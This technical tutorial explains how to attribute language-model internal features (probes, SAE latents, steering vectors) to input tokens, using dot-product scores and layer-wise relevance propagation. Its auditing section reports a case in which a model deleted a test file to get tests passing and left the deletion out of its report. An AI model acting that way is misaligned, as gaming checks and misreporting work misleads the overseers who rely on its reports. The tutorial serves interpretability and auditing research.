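# Tracing a language model's internal features to input tokens: layer-wise relevance propagation and dot-product attribution

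## Features, activations and the question of which tokens caused them

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. To do this, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers have found that some patterns in these numbers, called features, represent recognisable concepts, such as positive sentiment, the state of California, a bug in a piece of code, or deception. Token attribution for internal features means working out which words in a given text made a feature active. Dot-product attribution scores each word by how active the feature is at that word's position. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the feature's value and passes credit backwards through the network to the words that contributed to it. The two methods can disagree because a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models,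 moves information between word positions.

### Positions, attention and the residual stream

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens (whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks), and each token takes one position in the sequence. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. It then keeps one vector per position, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. In the notation of *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), $x_i^l$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, and $x_i^0$ is the embedding.

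Each layer makes two additions. The first comes from attention:

$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h}\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}^{l,h}\, x_j^{l-1} W_{OV}^{l,h}$$

Here $h$ indexes the attention heads, which work in parallel. In each head, the attention weight $a_{i,j}$ gives how much position $i$ takes from position $j$, and the matrix $W_{OV}$ transforms the content on its way. To compute the weights, the head takes the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) of a query vector at position $i$ with a key vector at each position $j$, then applies the softmax function, which turns the results into positive shares that sum to one. A head therefore does two separable jobs, since the queries and keys determine which positions it reads from, and the value path, through $W_{OV}$, copies content from them. Any method that sends credit back through attention has to specify how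 to treat each job.

The inner sum runs only over $j \le i$ because a position can take in content only from itself and earlier positions.

The second addition comes from a small feedforward network, which many papers call an MLP (multilayer perceptron):

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + g\!\left(x_i^{\text{mid},l} W_{\text{in}}^l\right) W_{\text{out}}^l$$

where $g$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. Only the index $i$ appears in this formula, so the MLP works inside one position. The same holds for layer normalisation, which modern models apply before each block and which the two formulas leave out for brevity. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Some models, Llama 2 among them, use a variant that skips the subtraction.

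An MLP's output at a position can depend on earlier tokens as well as the token there. Arora (2022) points out in *Some intuitions about transformers* that MLPs and normalisation layers do not refer to other positions, but they can use whatever attention has already brought in. After the first layer, the vector at position $i$ is therefore in general a function of every token from the first up to the $i$-th. The convenient phrase "the activation on the word *bank*" gives the vector's position without specifying which tokens contributed to its content.

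### Four forms of feature

The field has no agreed definition of a feature, but Ferrando and colleagues report that the term typically means a human-interpretable property of the input. For attribution, we can define a feature as a number that a researcher computes from an activation to represent a concept. Most methods for computing this number rely on the linear representation hypothesis that models encode concepts as directions in activation space. Under this hypothesis, the dot product of an activation with a concept's direction measures how strongly the concept is present.

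The simplest direction is a difference of means. One collects activations $x_p$ from a set $P$ of examples with the concept and $x_n$ from a set $N$ without it, and subtracts the averages:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} x_p \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n \in N} x_n, \qquad s_i = v \cdot x_i$$

The number $s_i$ is the feature's value at position $i$. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) obtained a sentiment direction in this way from templated film reviews, half with a positive adjective and half with a negative one, using the activation at the adjective. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic subtracted activations on matched pairs of prompts to get, for example, a vector for an agent's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers call such a vector a steering vector when they add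 a multiple of it to the residual stream, or subtract one, to change what the model writes.

A linear probe is a classifier that a researcher trains on activations with labels. In its logistic form it gives the probability

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x_i + b)}}$$

with learned weights $w$ and, in most implementations, a constant $b$. The quantity $w \cdot x_i + b$, the probe's logit, is the natural one to trace, because the probability flattens out near 0 and 1. Probes and mean differences can land on nearly the same direction. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 99.1% between the two, although the least similar pair among their five methods reached only 72.6%. A good probe has a known weakness, which Ferrando and colleagues stress: high accuracy shows that the activation correlates with the label, and gives no evidence that the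 model uses the information.

Using a neuron as a feature requires no labelled examples. A neuron is a single entry in the hidden layer of the MLP, $n_{i,u} = g(x_i^{\text{mid}} \cdot w_{\text{in},u})$, where $w_{\text{in},u}$ is the $u$-th column of $W_{\text{in}}$. However, most neurons respond to several apparently unrelated kinds of input. One explanation is superposition, the idea that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts must overlap.

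Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo the overlap. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions out of a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a latent, with the value

$$f_k(x_i) = \text{ReLU}\!\left(w_{\text{enc},k} \cdot x_i + b_k\right), \qquad \hat{x}_i = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_k f_k(x_i)\, d_k$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $d_k$ is the latent's direction in the dictionary and $\hat{x}_i$ is the reconstruction. Training penalises the reconstruction error and also the size of the latent values, which keeps most of them at zero. Some SAEs, such as the one in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), first subtract $b_{\text{dec}}$ from the activation, which only shifts the constant $b_k$. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million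 latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance, so a good part of the activation may fall outside the dictionary altogether.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) treats a latent as a pair of vectors. The encoder vector determines whether the latent is active, and the decoder vector determines what an active latent contributes to the residual stream. The two vectors may point in different directions, and the encoder vector determines the activation value we want to explain.

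### Where a feature is active, what made it active, and what it does

All four formulas take the vector at a single position as input. Applied to a text, each returns one number per token, which researchers usually display as coloured highlighting. The highlighting shows where the feature is active, but readers can easily mistake it for showing which input tokens made the feature active. Knowing both would still not establish what the feature does to the model's output.

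An example from Templeton and colleagues distinguishes where a latent is active, what causes it to be active and how it affects the output. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet the unfinished text *John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels* and looked at the active latents. One of them, which stands for sadness, crying and grief, was active on "John feels". Those words aren't sad in themselves and could just as well introduce "great". The quotation, above all the word "alone", distinguishes this text from a cheerful one. Since the MLP cannot look at other positions, attention must have carried something forward from there. An analyst looking for the cause should therefore expect to find it at "alone", several tokens before the ones that would be highlighted for the latent's activity. To measure effects on the output, the researchers set each active latent to zero in turn (an ablation) and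 recorded the change in the model's preference for "sad" over "happy". The sadness latent was one of the two with the largest effect.

Tigges and colleagues found that models more generally gather sentiment at commas, full stops and names, which have no sentiment of their own, and read it from there later. The researchers deleted the sentiment direction from the activations at every token while the model classified film reviews. The model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy, with 36 of those percentage points due to the commas alone. A comma can therefore carry a strong sentiment value that the model uses, even though the positive word is elsewhere in the text.

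For many features, the difference between where the feature is active and which tokens caused it may be small. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined the latents that had ranked highest as candidates for reasoning features. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of them had more than half of their total activation on 30 tokens of the vocabulary. A latent that responds to a particular word tends to be active on that word, so its position and cause are the same. Position and cause differ for abstract features, which are often the ones people care about.

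How strongly a latent activates is also a poor guide to how much it affects the output. In an example from "Scaling Monosemanticity" (Templeton et al., 2024), Claude 3 Sonnet was asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. A latent for California was active, though the prompt never names the state. It was among the five latents whose ablation most affected the answer "Sacramento", but it ranked only 97th by activation strength. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest ablation effect. "Scaling Monosemanticity" calls the example somewhat cherry-picked, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

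Liu and Deng find a similar separation in the weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, many early-layer latents have encoder vectors that line up with a coherent group of input tokens, while in late layers the decoder vectors instead line up with a coherent group of output tokens. Their analysis identifies which tokens in the vocabulary tend to switch a latent on, but not which tokens did so in a given prompt.

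### Attribution and faithfulness

Attribution divides credit for one number among the inputs that led to it. The number is usually the model's score for its next token, but it can also be a feature's value $s_t$ at a chosen layer and position $t$. For a feature's value, an attribution method returns one score for each token from the first to the $t$-th. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, recommends this use for both probes and SAE latents. For example, if a latent represents politeness, attribution should highlight markers such as "please".

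Several recent papers use related methods. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) makes a probe's direction the target of circuit tracing, a technique for mapping which internal features feed into which others. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) passes the importance of SAE latents back through the encoder to the input tokens. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) scores tokens for probes that identify the relation between two entities. For the relation "crosses", the highest-scoring tokens were typically words like "crosses" and "bridge". Across the whole dataset, however, the high-scoring tokens only weakly matched the words most characteristic of each relation.

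Such a mismatch could mean that the probe relies on something subtler than vocabulary, or that the scores are wrong. A reader cannot tell which by looking at the highlighted words, because "bridge" will seem convincing whether or not the model used it. Researchers therefore want the scores to be faithful, meaning that they match the measured effect of changing the tokens. If "alone" gets most of the credit for the sadness latent, then replacing or removing "alone" should lower the latent's value more than replacing or removing "right".

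### What an auditor needs to know

Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception, secrecy and manipulation, but warned against reading too much into them, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. Suppose an auditor checking a model for hidden or unwanted behaviour finds a deception latent active while the model is writing its answer. The latent may be active because the user asked about a confidence trickster in a novel, or because an instruction gave the model a reason to hide something from the user. Both cases can produce the same highlighting on the same words of the answer. Tracing the latent's value back to the novel or to the instruction would help a lot in telling them apart.

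Developers already use such features to read transcripts. In one case from Anthropic's system card, the task was to make five failing tests pass without modifying the test files. Claude Mythos Preview broke another test in the process, deleted the file that contained it, and did not mention the deletion in its report. A feature related to self-aware rule breaking was active as the model deleted the tests. An auditor would also want to know what activated it. It could have been the ban on modifying test files, the system prompt's promise of reward for passing tests, or the model's own earlier remark that removing a file is different from modifying one. If it was the ban, that would suggest that the model had registered the rule it was breaking. If it was the promise of reward, that would point to the incentive, which the developer can change.

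The third candidate raises a separate difficulty because the model wrote that remark itself. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) points out that previously generated tokens are both outputs of the model and inputs to the next step, so a high score on them may be correct and still not answer a question about the prompt. One remedy is to hold the generated text fixed and divide the credit among the prompt tokens only, but this leaves out the prompt's influence on what the model wrote earlier.

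## Dot-product attribution and why it misses earlier context

Dot-product attribution takes a feature's value at each position as the score of the token there. For a feature with direction $v$,

$$s_t = v \cdot h_t$$

where $h_t$ is the residual stream at position $t$ after the layer at which the researcher reads the feature. A single run of the model over the text supplies every $h_t$. The score is useful for finding and monitoring features, but it assigns to token $t$ everything that attention has brought there from earlier tokens.

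### Variants of the score

Researchers often subtract a mean activation $\mu$, computed over some reference set of texts, before taking the dot product:

$$v \cdot (h_t - \mu) = s_t - v \cdot \mu$$

The correction shifts the score at every position by the same amount. A positive score then means "more than usual", but the correction cannot change which token scores highest or by how much.

A related correction changes $v$ instead. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they averaged the activations on stories about characters who feel it and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then computed the top principal components of activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, enough to cover half of the variance, and removed them from each vector.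 This has the same effect on the score as removing them from every activation, so unlike a constant shift it can change which tokens score highest. In their case it smoothed some of the token-to-token fluctuation and left the qualitative findings unchanged.

Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors:

$$\cos(v, h_t) = \frac{v \cdot h_t}{\|v\|\,\|h_t\|}$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1 and measures alignment regardless of the vectors' lengths. Because $\|h_t\|$ differs between positions, it can rank tokens differently from the plain dot product. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which uses concept vectors only to monitor text, reports scores of this kind.

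For an SAE latent, the score is the latent's value, which is the dot product with its encoder vector plus a bias, set to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The threshold is zero for ReLU and a learned positive number for a variant called JumpReLU. TopK SAEs also zero all but the $k$ largest positive values at each position. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) uses $k = 64$, so a latent in its SAEs can be zero at a position because 64 others were larger there. The zeros make the scores easier to read than those from a raw direction, but they hide values that fell just short of the cutoff.

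A heatmap colours each token by its score. If the darkest colour goes to the highest score in each text, every text will have a dark token, even if the feature is absent. Sofroniew and colleagues instead highlighted tokens that scored above the 90th percentile over a large dataset, which makes the highlighting comparable across texts.

The heatmap also depends on the layer used. In a comparison between statements of feeling an emotion and statements of not feeling it, the emotion's vector was about equally active on the emotion word in both at early layers. By late layers, its activity had dropped to near zero in the negated statements. A heatmap would therefore mark "happy" in "not feeling happy" at an early layer but not at a late one.

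### Very large activations at a few positions

In many language models, a few positions have activations far larger than the rest. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that these activations are hundreds or even thousands of times the size of those at other tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces them in the Llama and Qwen model families to one or two early blocks, which write extreme values into a few fixed entries of the residual stream, typically at the first token or at delimiters. The values persist through the middle layers until late blocks cancel them. Researchers often read features from those middle layers.

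The dot product multiplies each entry of $v$ by the matching entry of the activation and adds up the results, so even a small entry of $v$ can matter where the activation is very large. Suppose an entry of $v$ is 0.01 and the first token's activation there is 1,000. That entry alone adds 10 to the first token's score. This may be more than the feature ever contributes on a relevant word, in which case the first token would get the darkest colour in text after text. Mean-centring does not help, since it shifts all positions equally. Cosine similarity reduces the problem because it divides by the activation's length, which is also large at the first token.

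A difference-of-means direction may largely avoid the problem. Sun and colleagues found that the large values produce nearly constant representations, so they should cancel in the subtraction if both sets of examples contain the affected positions in equal proportion. Sofroniew and colleagues started averaging at the 50th token of each story, because the emotion should be apparent by then, and this also excluded the first token.

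The usual remedy is to drop the first position, but this works only for some models. Delisle and Tan measured how much of the variance in middle-layer activations lies along a single direction. Leaving out the first position cut that share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but it stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Deleting the special token that many models expect at the start of a text isn't safe either. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that this removed the massive activations from Gemma-2 models but made them worse at predicting text. Filtering out unusually long activation vectors is more reliable. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs at 5, 10 and 20 times the median length for one set of Qwen SAEs, and each removed only about 0.8% of activations.

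SAE latents can have the same problem. In each of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, between 38 and 106 latents together reconstructed the dominant direction, and separately trained SAEs used different latents for this. Many of these latents ranked near the top by ablation effect. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second SAE trained from a different random start. Heatmaps of latents chosen by ablation effect may therefore show the model's outliers rather than a concept.

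### Locating and monitoring a feature

With outlying positions removed, the dot-product score works well as a measure of how strongly an activation points along a given direction. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) applies it to character traits such as sycophancy (insincere flattery) and a tendency to make up facts. For each trait, the researchers built a difference-of-means vector from responses with and without it. They then wrote system prompts ranging from discouraging the trait to encouraging it, and projected the activations onto the vector (took their dot product with it). The projection predicted whether the response would show the trait before the model had written anything. Anthropic's *assistant axis* work uses a single direction in the same way to detect when a model drifts from its usual assistant character.

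Sofroniew and colleagues measured emotion scores on eight prompts at two positions, the end of the user's message and the colon that introduces the assistant's reply. Scores at the colon correlated at 0.87 with the average scores over the reply, compared with 0.59 for scores at the end of the user's message. Eight prompts is a small sample, but the result makes sense because the colon is the last position before the reply, where the model can use the whole prompt.

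The same projections can help to select training data. Anthropic scored samples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations, by how far they would push a model towards a trait. Models trained on the samples with the highest sycophancy scores became the most sycophantic. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, derive such scores from a more principled quantity, the change in a feature's value $f_v$ on a test text if a training example $z$ had slightly more weight. Influence functions, a standard tool for estimating the effect of training examples, give this as

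$$I_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta f_v(x_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives. The derivation first replaces $H$ by the identity matrix. Applying the chain rule at the layer where the feature lives then leaves $-v^{\top} M\, \nabla_h \mathcal{L}(z)$, in which the matrix $M$ describes how changes to the parameters link the test text's activation to the training text's. Replacing $M$ by the identity as well leaves the extent to which training on $z$ pushes the activation along $v$. The last step estimates that push from two activations, one on the training answer $y$ and one on the answer $y'$ that the model would give itself:

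$$v \cdot \left[h(x, y) - h(x, y')\right]$$

This is the projection difference that Anthropic used. Without its second term it becomes the plain dot product.

On 1,000 training examples, the plain dot product took 57 seconds, the projection difference took 142 seconds and the full calculation took 1,170 seconds. To test the scores, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets that induce broad misbehaviour, then removed the highest-scoring examples and trained again. The full calculation did best on every dataset, and in many settings the shortcuts performed about as well as ordinary influence functions.

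Setting $M$ to the identity discards everything specific to the pair of texts, so the retraining results are better evidence for the shortcuts than the derivation is. The plain dot product also gives high scores to examples that resemble what the model already writes, and the model would learn little from these. The result concerns the credit due to a whole training example, so it does not justify dividing credit among the tokens of a prompt.

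### What the activation at one position contains

The colon before the assistant's reply has no emotional content of its own, so its emotion score must come from other tokens. Unrolling the layer-by-layer formulas for the residual stream, as Ferrando and colleagues do for the model's output, shows how it gets there. Write $m_t^l$ for the MLP's output at position $t$ in layer $l$, and let $\ell$ be the layer at which we read the feature. Leaving out normalisation as before,

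$$h_t = x_t^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{\ell} m_t^l + \sum_{l=1}^{\ell} \sum_h \sum_{j \le t} a_{t,j}^{l,h}\, x_j^{l-1} W_{OV}^{l,h}$$

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) and *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) both start from this additive picture. Since the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, the score splits in the same way:

$$s_t = v \cdot x_t^0 + \sum_{l} v \cdot m_t^l + \sum_{j \le t} \sum_{l,h} a_{t,j}^{l,h} \left(x_j^{l-1} W_{OV}^{l,h}\right) \cdot v$$

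The first term depends only on the token at $t$. The middle term can also depend on earlier tokens, through the MLPs' input. The last term contains a contribution from every position up to $t$.

Earlier tokens do affect $s_t$, often strongly, but the dot product method can't give them credit because it adds up all the terms and attributes the total to token $t$. It is therefore misleading to say without qualification that the method ignores context.

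The score at an earlier position $j$ measures how far $h_j$ points along $v$, but position $j$'s contribution to $s_t$ through a given head depends on how far $x_j^{l-1}$ points along $W_{OV}v$, which may be a quite different direction. So a token can supply most of a feature's value at a later position while scoring zero for that feature itself.

### A three-token example

A toy model with two-dimensional activations, a single attention head and no MLP illustrates this. The input consists of a start token, "river" and "bank", and the feature, with $v = (0, 1)$, represents the river sense of "bank". At each position, the head reads only strictly earlier positions and copies the first coordinate of what it reads into the second coordinate of the current position.

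Each attention logit (the query–key product that goes into the softmax) is 1.10 times the second coordinate of "bank" times the first coordinate of the source token. The logit is $1.10 \times 0.5 \times 2 = 1.10$ for "river" and 0 for the start token. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.75 for "river" and 0.25 for the start token. The head therefore adds $0.75 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 0 = 1.5$ to the second coordinate of "bank", which already had 0.5 from the embedding.

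| Token | Embedding | Activation after the head | Dot product with $v$ | Drop in the value at "bank" when the token's embedding becomes zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| river | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 | 1.5 |
| bank | (0, 0.5) | (0, 2) | 2 | 1.0 |

The dot products assign all the credit to "bank" and none to "river". But zeroing "river" has a larger effect than zeroing "bank", because the head then has nothing to copy and the value at "bank" falls from 2 to 0.5.

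Setting the embedding of "bank" to zero lowers the value to 1.0. Half of that drop is the loss of the embedding's own 0.5, and the other half comes from a change in the attention weights. Because the second coordinate at "bank" is now zero, both logits are 0, so the weight on "river" falls from 0.75 to 0.5 and the head adds 1.0 instead of 1.5.

The two drops add up to 2.5, which is more than the original value of 2. Half a unit is counted in both drops because it depends on both tokens. "River" supplies it and "bank" raises the weight at which the head reads it, so removing either token removes it. A method that divides exactly 2 among the tokens needs a rule for assigning that half unit, and the variants of LRP use different rules.

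### The effect of context on scores in a large model

Sofroniew and colleagues ran experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which they changed one thing in the prompt and kept the rest, so the cause of any difference is known. In one, a user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 milligrams of Tylenol or a life-threatening 8,000, and asks for help getting more. Early layers showed no systematic difference between the two prompts at the digit. In late layers, the vector for "terrified" was more active with the dangerous dose, and the difference peaked sharply where the assistant's reply begins. The dot product assigns that increase to the marker that opens the reply, although the only change was one digit in the user's message.

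In another pair, a user writes that married life has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then continues in identical words about "throwing a big anniversary party". Late layers still differed between the two versions over the shared words, and the gap in the "happy" score was largest at "throwing". Something similar happens with pronouns. When a text described one person as calm and another as feeling something else, then later referred to the calm person as "her", the vector for calm became active at "her" in the later layers. A heatmap would highlight the pronoun, and a reader would have to guess that the adjective was responsible.

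Other changes have mostly local effects. *Latent Undertow* (2026) measured how far a typo rotates a model's activations. The average rotation was between 43 and 56 degrees at the typo's own position, and it fell below 15% of that within about ten tokens. This supports using the dot product for features of spelling or word choice, where the token at $t$ supplies most of the relevant information.

It is weaker evidence for abstract features. Fifteen per cent of 50 degrees is 7.5 degrees, and a rotation of that size can change the dot product with a unit vector by up to 13% of the activation's length. Many features have values smaller than that.

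*Priors in Time* (2025) measures the share of an activation's variance that a linear combination of the preceding activations can reproduce. A high share would be a reason to distrust the dot product, but it would not show which token the information came from. Activations at neighbouring positions can be similar because both drew on the same earlier token.

### Splitting one attention step by source position

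The expansion suggests a partial repair. For the last layer before we read the feature, the attention output is a sum over source positions, and each term can go to the position it came from:

$$s_t = v \cdot x_t^{\ell-1} + \sum_{j \le t} c_{t,j} + v \cdot m_t^{\ell}, \qquad c_{t,j} = \sum_h a_{t,j}^{\ell,h} \left(x_j^{\ell-1} W_{OV}^{\ell,h}\right) \cdot v$$

In the toy model, this gives 1.5 to "river", 0.5 to "bank" and 0 to the start token, which is much closer to the measured effects. It still undercounts "bank", since removing that token has a measured effect of 1.0. The split treats the attention weights as fixed, so it omits the 0.5 that "bank" contributes by raising the weight on "river".

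The split also improves on reading the attention weights directly, which would have given the start token a quarter of the credit. Ferrando and colleagues warn that the weights alone overlook the size of the vectors they multiply. This matters in practice because some tokens, which Sun and colleagues call attention sinks, attract a large share of attention whatever their meaning. The term $c_{t,j}$ is zero when a source has nothing to contribute along $v$, even if its attention weight is large.

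*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) uses this split for SAEs trained on the combined output of a layer's heads. It splits the latent's pre-ReLU value, which is a linear function of the head outputs and equals the final value whenever the latent is active. One latent in the paper is active on the second "black" in a text like "blackboard … black", where "board" may come next. A heatmap of its activity marks the second "black", while the split can pick out the earlier position that the heads took their information from.

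TokenScore, from *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, does the same for a probe. The probe's inputs $x_m$ are single entries $d_m$ of the outputs of heads $h_m$, at the position just before the model writes the second of two entities. If $\Delta(t,j)$ is what a head copies from token $j$ to that position $t$, then

$$\text{TokenScore}(j) = \sum_m \Delta W_m \left[\Delta_{h_m}(t, j)\right]_{d_m}$$

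Here $\Delta W_m$ is the probe's weight on input $m$ for the relation it predicted, minus a weighted average of its weights for the other relations. Because the probe takes only head outputs as input, the scores split all of its evidence among source tokens. The paper notes that these scores explain the probe's decision, not the model's own computation.

Its accuracy figures also indicate that the evidence is spread across more than one token. On Llama-3.1-8B, with five relations to choose from, probes reached 91.1% using what each head had collected from all source tokens, but 64.6% using only what the heads had collected from the last token of the first entity.

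All these splits recover only the last step of the path from the input tokens. The vector $x_j^{\ell-1}$ that the head copies from position $j$ already mixes information from every position up to $j$. Suppose the toy text read "river, bank", and one layer copied the content of "river" to the comma before a second layer copied it from the comma to "bank". The split would then attribute the result to the comma. Models do store information this way. For example, Tigges and colleagues found sentiment stored at commas. Adding up the splits for several layers, as TokenScore can, doesn't solve the problem, because each split still goes back only to the position its own layer read from.

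The next step is to repeat the split, dividing the comma's vector among its own sources and so on back to the embeddings. Kissane and colleagues built a tool that does this for GPT-2 small, but only from one attention layer to another. It holds the attention weights and normalisation factors fixed so that each step stays linear. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to the sum of its inputs, so its output is not a sum of separate contributions from each input, and tracing back through it requires a rule for dividing that output.

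## The basic rules of relevance propagation

LRP has such a rule for every operation in a network. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP for image classifiers, to find which pixels led a network to label an image as, say, a cat. The method splits the output value among the units of the last layer in proportion to what each contributed. It then splits each unit's share among the units in the layer before, and so on down to the pixels. In a language model, token embeddings take the place of pixels, and the value to split can be a feature's value $s_t$.

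### Conservation and the proportional split

The share that a unit receives is its relevance, $R$. Bach and colleagues require the total relevance to be the same at every layer:

$$s_t = \sum_j R_j^{(\ell)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(0)}$$

Conservation means that the total relevance, summed over all units at all positions, is the same at every layer, down to the embeddings at layer 0. Each unit $j$ sends a message $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ back to every unit $i$ that fed into it. The messages leaving $j$ must add up to its relevance $R_j$, and the messages arriving at $i$ add up to $R_i$. If this holds at every unit, the total cannot change from one layer to the next.

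In a linear layer, $z_j = \sum_i u_i w_{ij} + b_j$, input $i$ contributes $u_i w_{ij}$ to output $j$. The proportional split is then

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{u_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\, \text{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

This is the ε-rule, and the small positive number $\varepsilon$ is its stabiliser. For example, if $\varepsilon$ and the bias $b_j$ are zero, a unit with inputs 3 and 1 and weights 2 and −2 receives contributions of 6 and −2, so $z_j = 4$. If the unit's relevance is 2, the first input gets $\tfrac{6}{4} \times 2 = 3$ and the second gets $\tfrac{-2}{4} \times 2 = -1$. The negative share means that the second input reduced support for the feature by lowering the unit's value. If the unit's relevance were −2, the signs would be reversed, because an input that lowers a unit with negative relevance supports the feature.

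The stabiliser matters when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 6 and −5.9, $z_j$ is 0.1, and a relevance of 2 is split into shares of 120 and −118. Setting $\varepsilon = 0.1$ halves the shares to 60 and −59, but these add up to 1 rather than 2, so the stabiliser has absorbed half of the relevance. LXT, a software library for LRP on transformers, sets $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-6}$ by default, which prevents division by zero and otherwise changes very little.

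Image models often need a rule that damps cancelling contributions more strongly than the ε-rule does. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) found that scores for vision transformers were noisy without such a rule. They saw no such noise in language models, where they use the ε-rule for all linear layers.

### Why bias terms absorb relevance

The bias $b_j$ is part of $z_j$ but comes from no input. If the example unit has a bias of 1, then $z_j = 5$, and the inputs get 2.4 and −0.8 of the unit's relevance of 2. Together that is 1.6, and the missing 0.4 is the bias's share. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the general formula is

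$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \left(1 - \frac{b_j}{z_j}\right)$$

A bias can also add relevance. If $b_j = -2$, then $z_j = 2$ and the inputs get 6 and −2, which sum to 4, twice the unit's relevance.

The usual practice is to treat the bias as one more input whose activation is always 1. Total relevance is still conserved, but the token scores alone no longer add up to $s_t$. This is reasonable because a bias contributes the same amount whatever the text.

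Achtibat and colleagues show that both ways of forcing all the relevance onto the inputs can fail. Spreading the bias's share equally can give relevance to an input whose activation is zero, and the next step back then divides by that zero. Leaving the bias out of the denominator can reverse the signs of the inputs' relevance. If the contributions are 6 and −2 and the bias is −5, the unit's value is −1, but the contributions alone add up to 4.

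Biases absorb some of the relevance, so setting them all to zero also provides a way to test an implementation. The token scores should then add up exactly to the starting value (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*). If they don't, the code probably has an error.

### Residual additions

When a block adds its output $m$ to the residual stream $x$, each entry of the result is a sum of two numbers. This is a linear layer with both weights equal to 1, so the ε-rule applies to each entry. If the stream holds 9 and the block adds 1, the stream receives 90% of the relevance and the block receives 10%. If the stream holds 5 and the block adds −4, a relevance of 1 is split into 5 for the stream and −4 for the block.

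The residual stream and the block's output get the same gradient, even if the block added nothing, because a gradient measures sensitivity and their sum is equally sensitive to both. Gradient × input solves this problem by multiplying each gradient by the corresponding activation. It agrees with the ε-rule on linear operations, so its differences from LRP come from the nonlinear parts of the network.

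### Activation functions

Because the nonlinear function $g$ in an MLP acts on each entry separately, there is only one input to receive the relevance, and it passes through unchanged:

$$R_{\text{in}} = R_{\text{out}}$$

Gradient × input would use $z\,g'(z)$ here instead of the output $g(z)$, where $g'$ is the slope of $g$. The two are equal for ReLU but differ for SiLU, $z/(1+e^{-z})$, which many recent models use, including the Llama family.

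| Input $z$ | Output SiLU$(z)$ | Input × slope |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.24 | +0.18 |
| −1.28 | −0.28 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 2.18 |

At $z = -2$, gradient × input has the wrong sign, and near $z = -1.28$ it is close to zero and misses the unit's contribution because the curve is flat there. The slope correctly predicts the effect of a very small change in $z$, but it is a poor measure of the unit's current contribution.

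### Normalisation layers

The variant of layer normalisation in Llama models, RMSNorm, divides each entry by a measure of the whole vector's size and multiplies it by a learned constant $\gamma_i$:

$$f_i(x) = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i}{r(x)}, \qquad r(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}\textstyle\sum_k x_k^2 + \eta}$$

where $N$ is the number of entries and $\eta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling $x$ almost exactly doubles $r(x)$, so the output hardly changes. Gradient × input, summed over the entries of $x$, measures the effect of scaling the whole vector, and it therefore almost vanishes:

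$$\sum_k x_k \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_k} = f_i(x)\,\frac{\eta}{r(x)^2}$$

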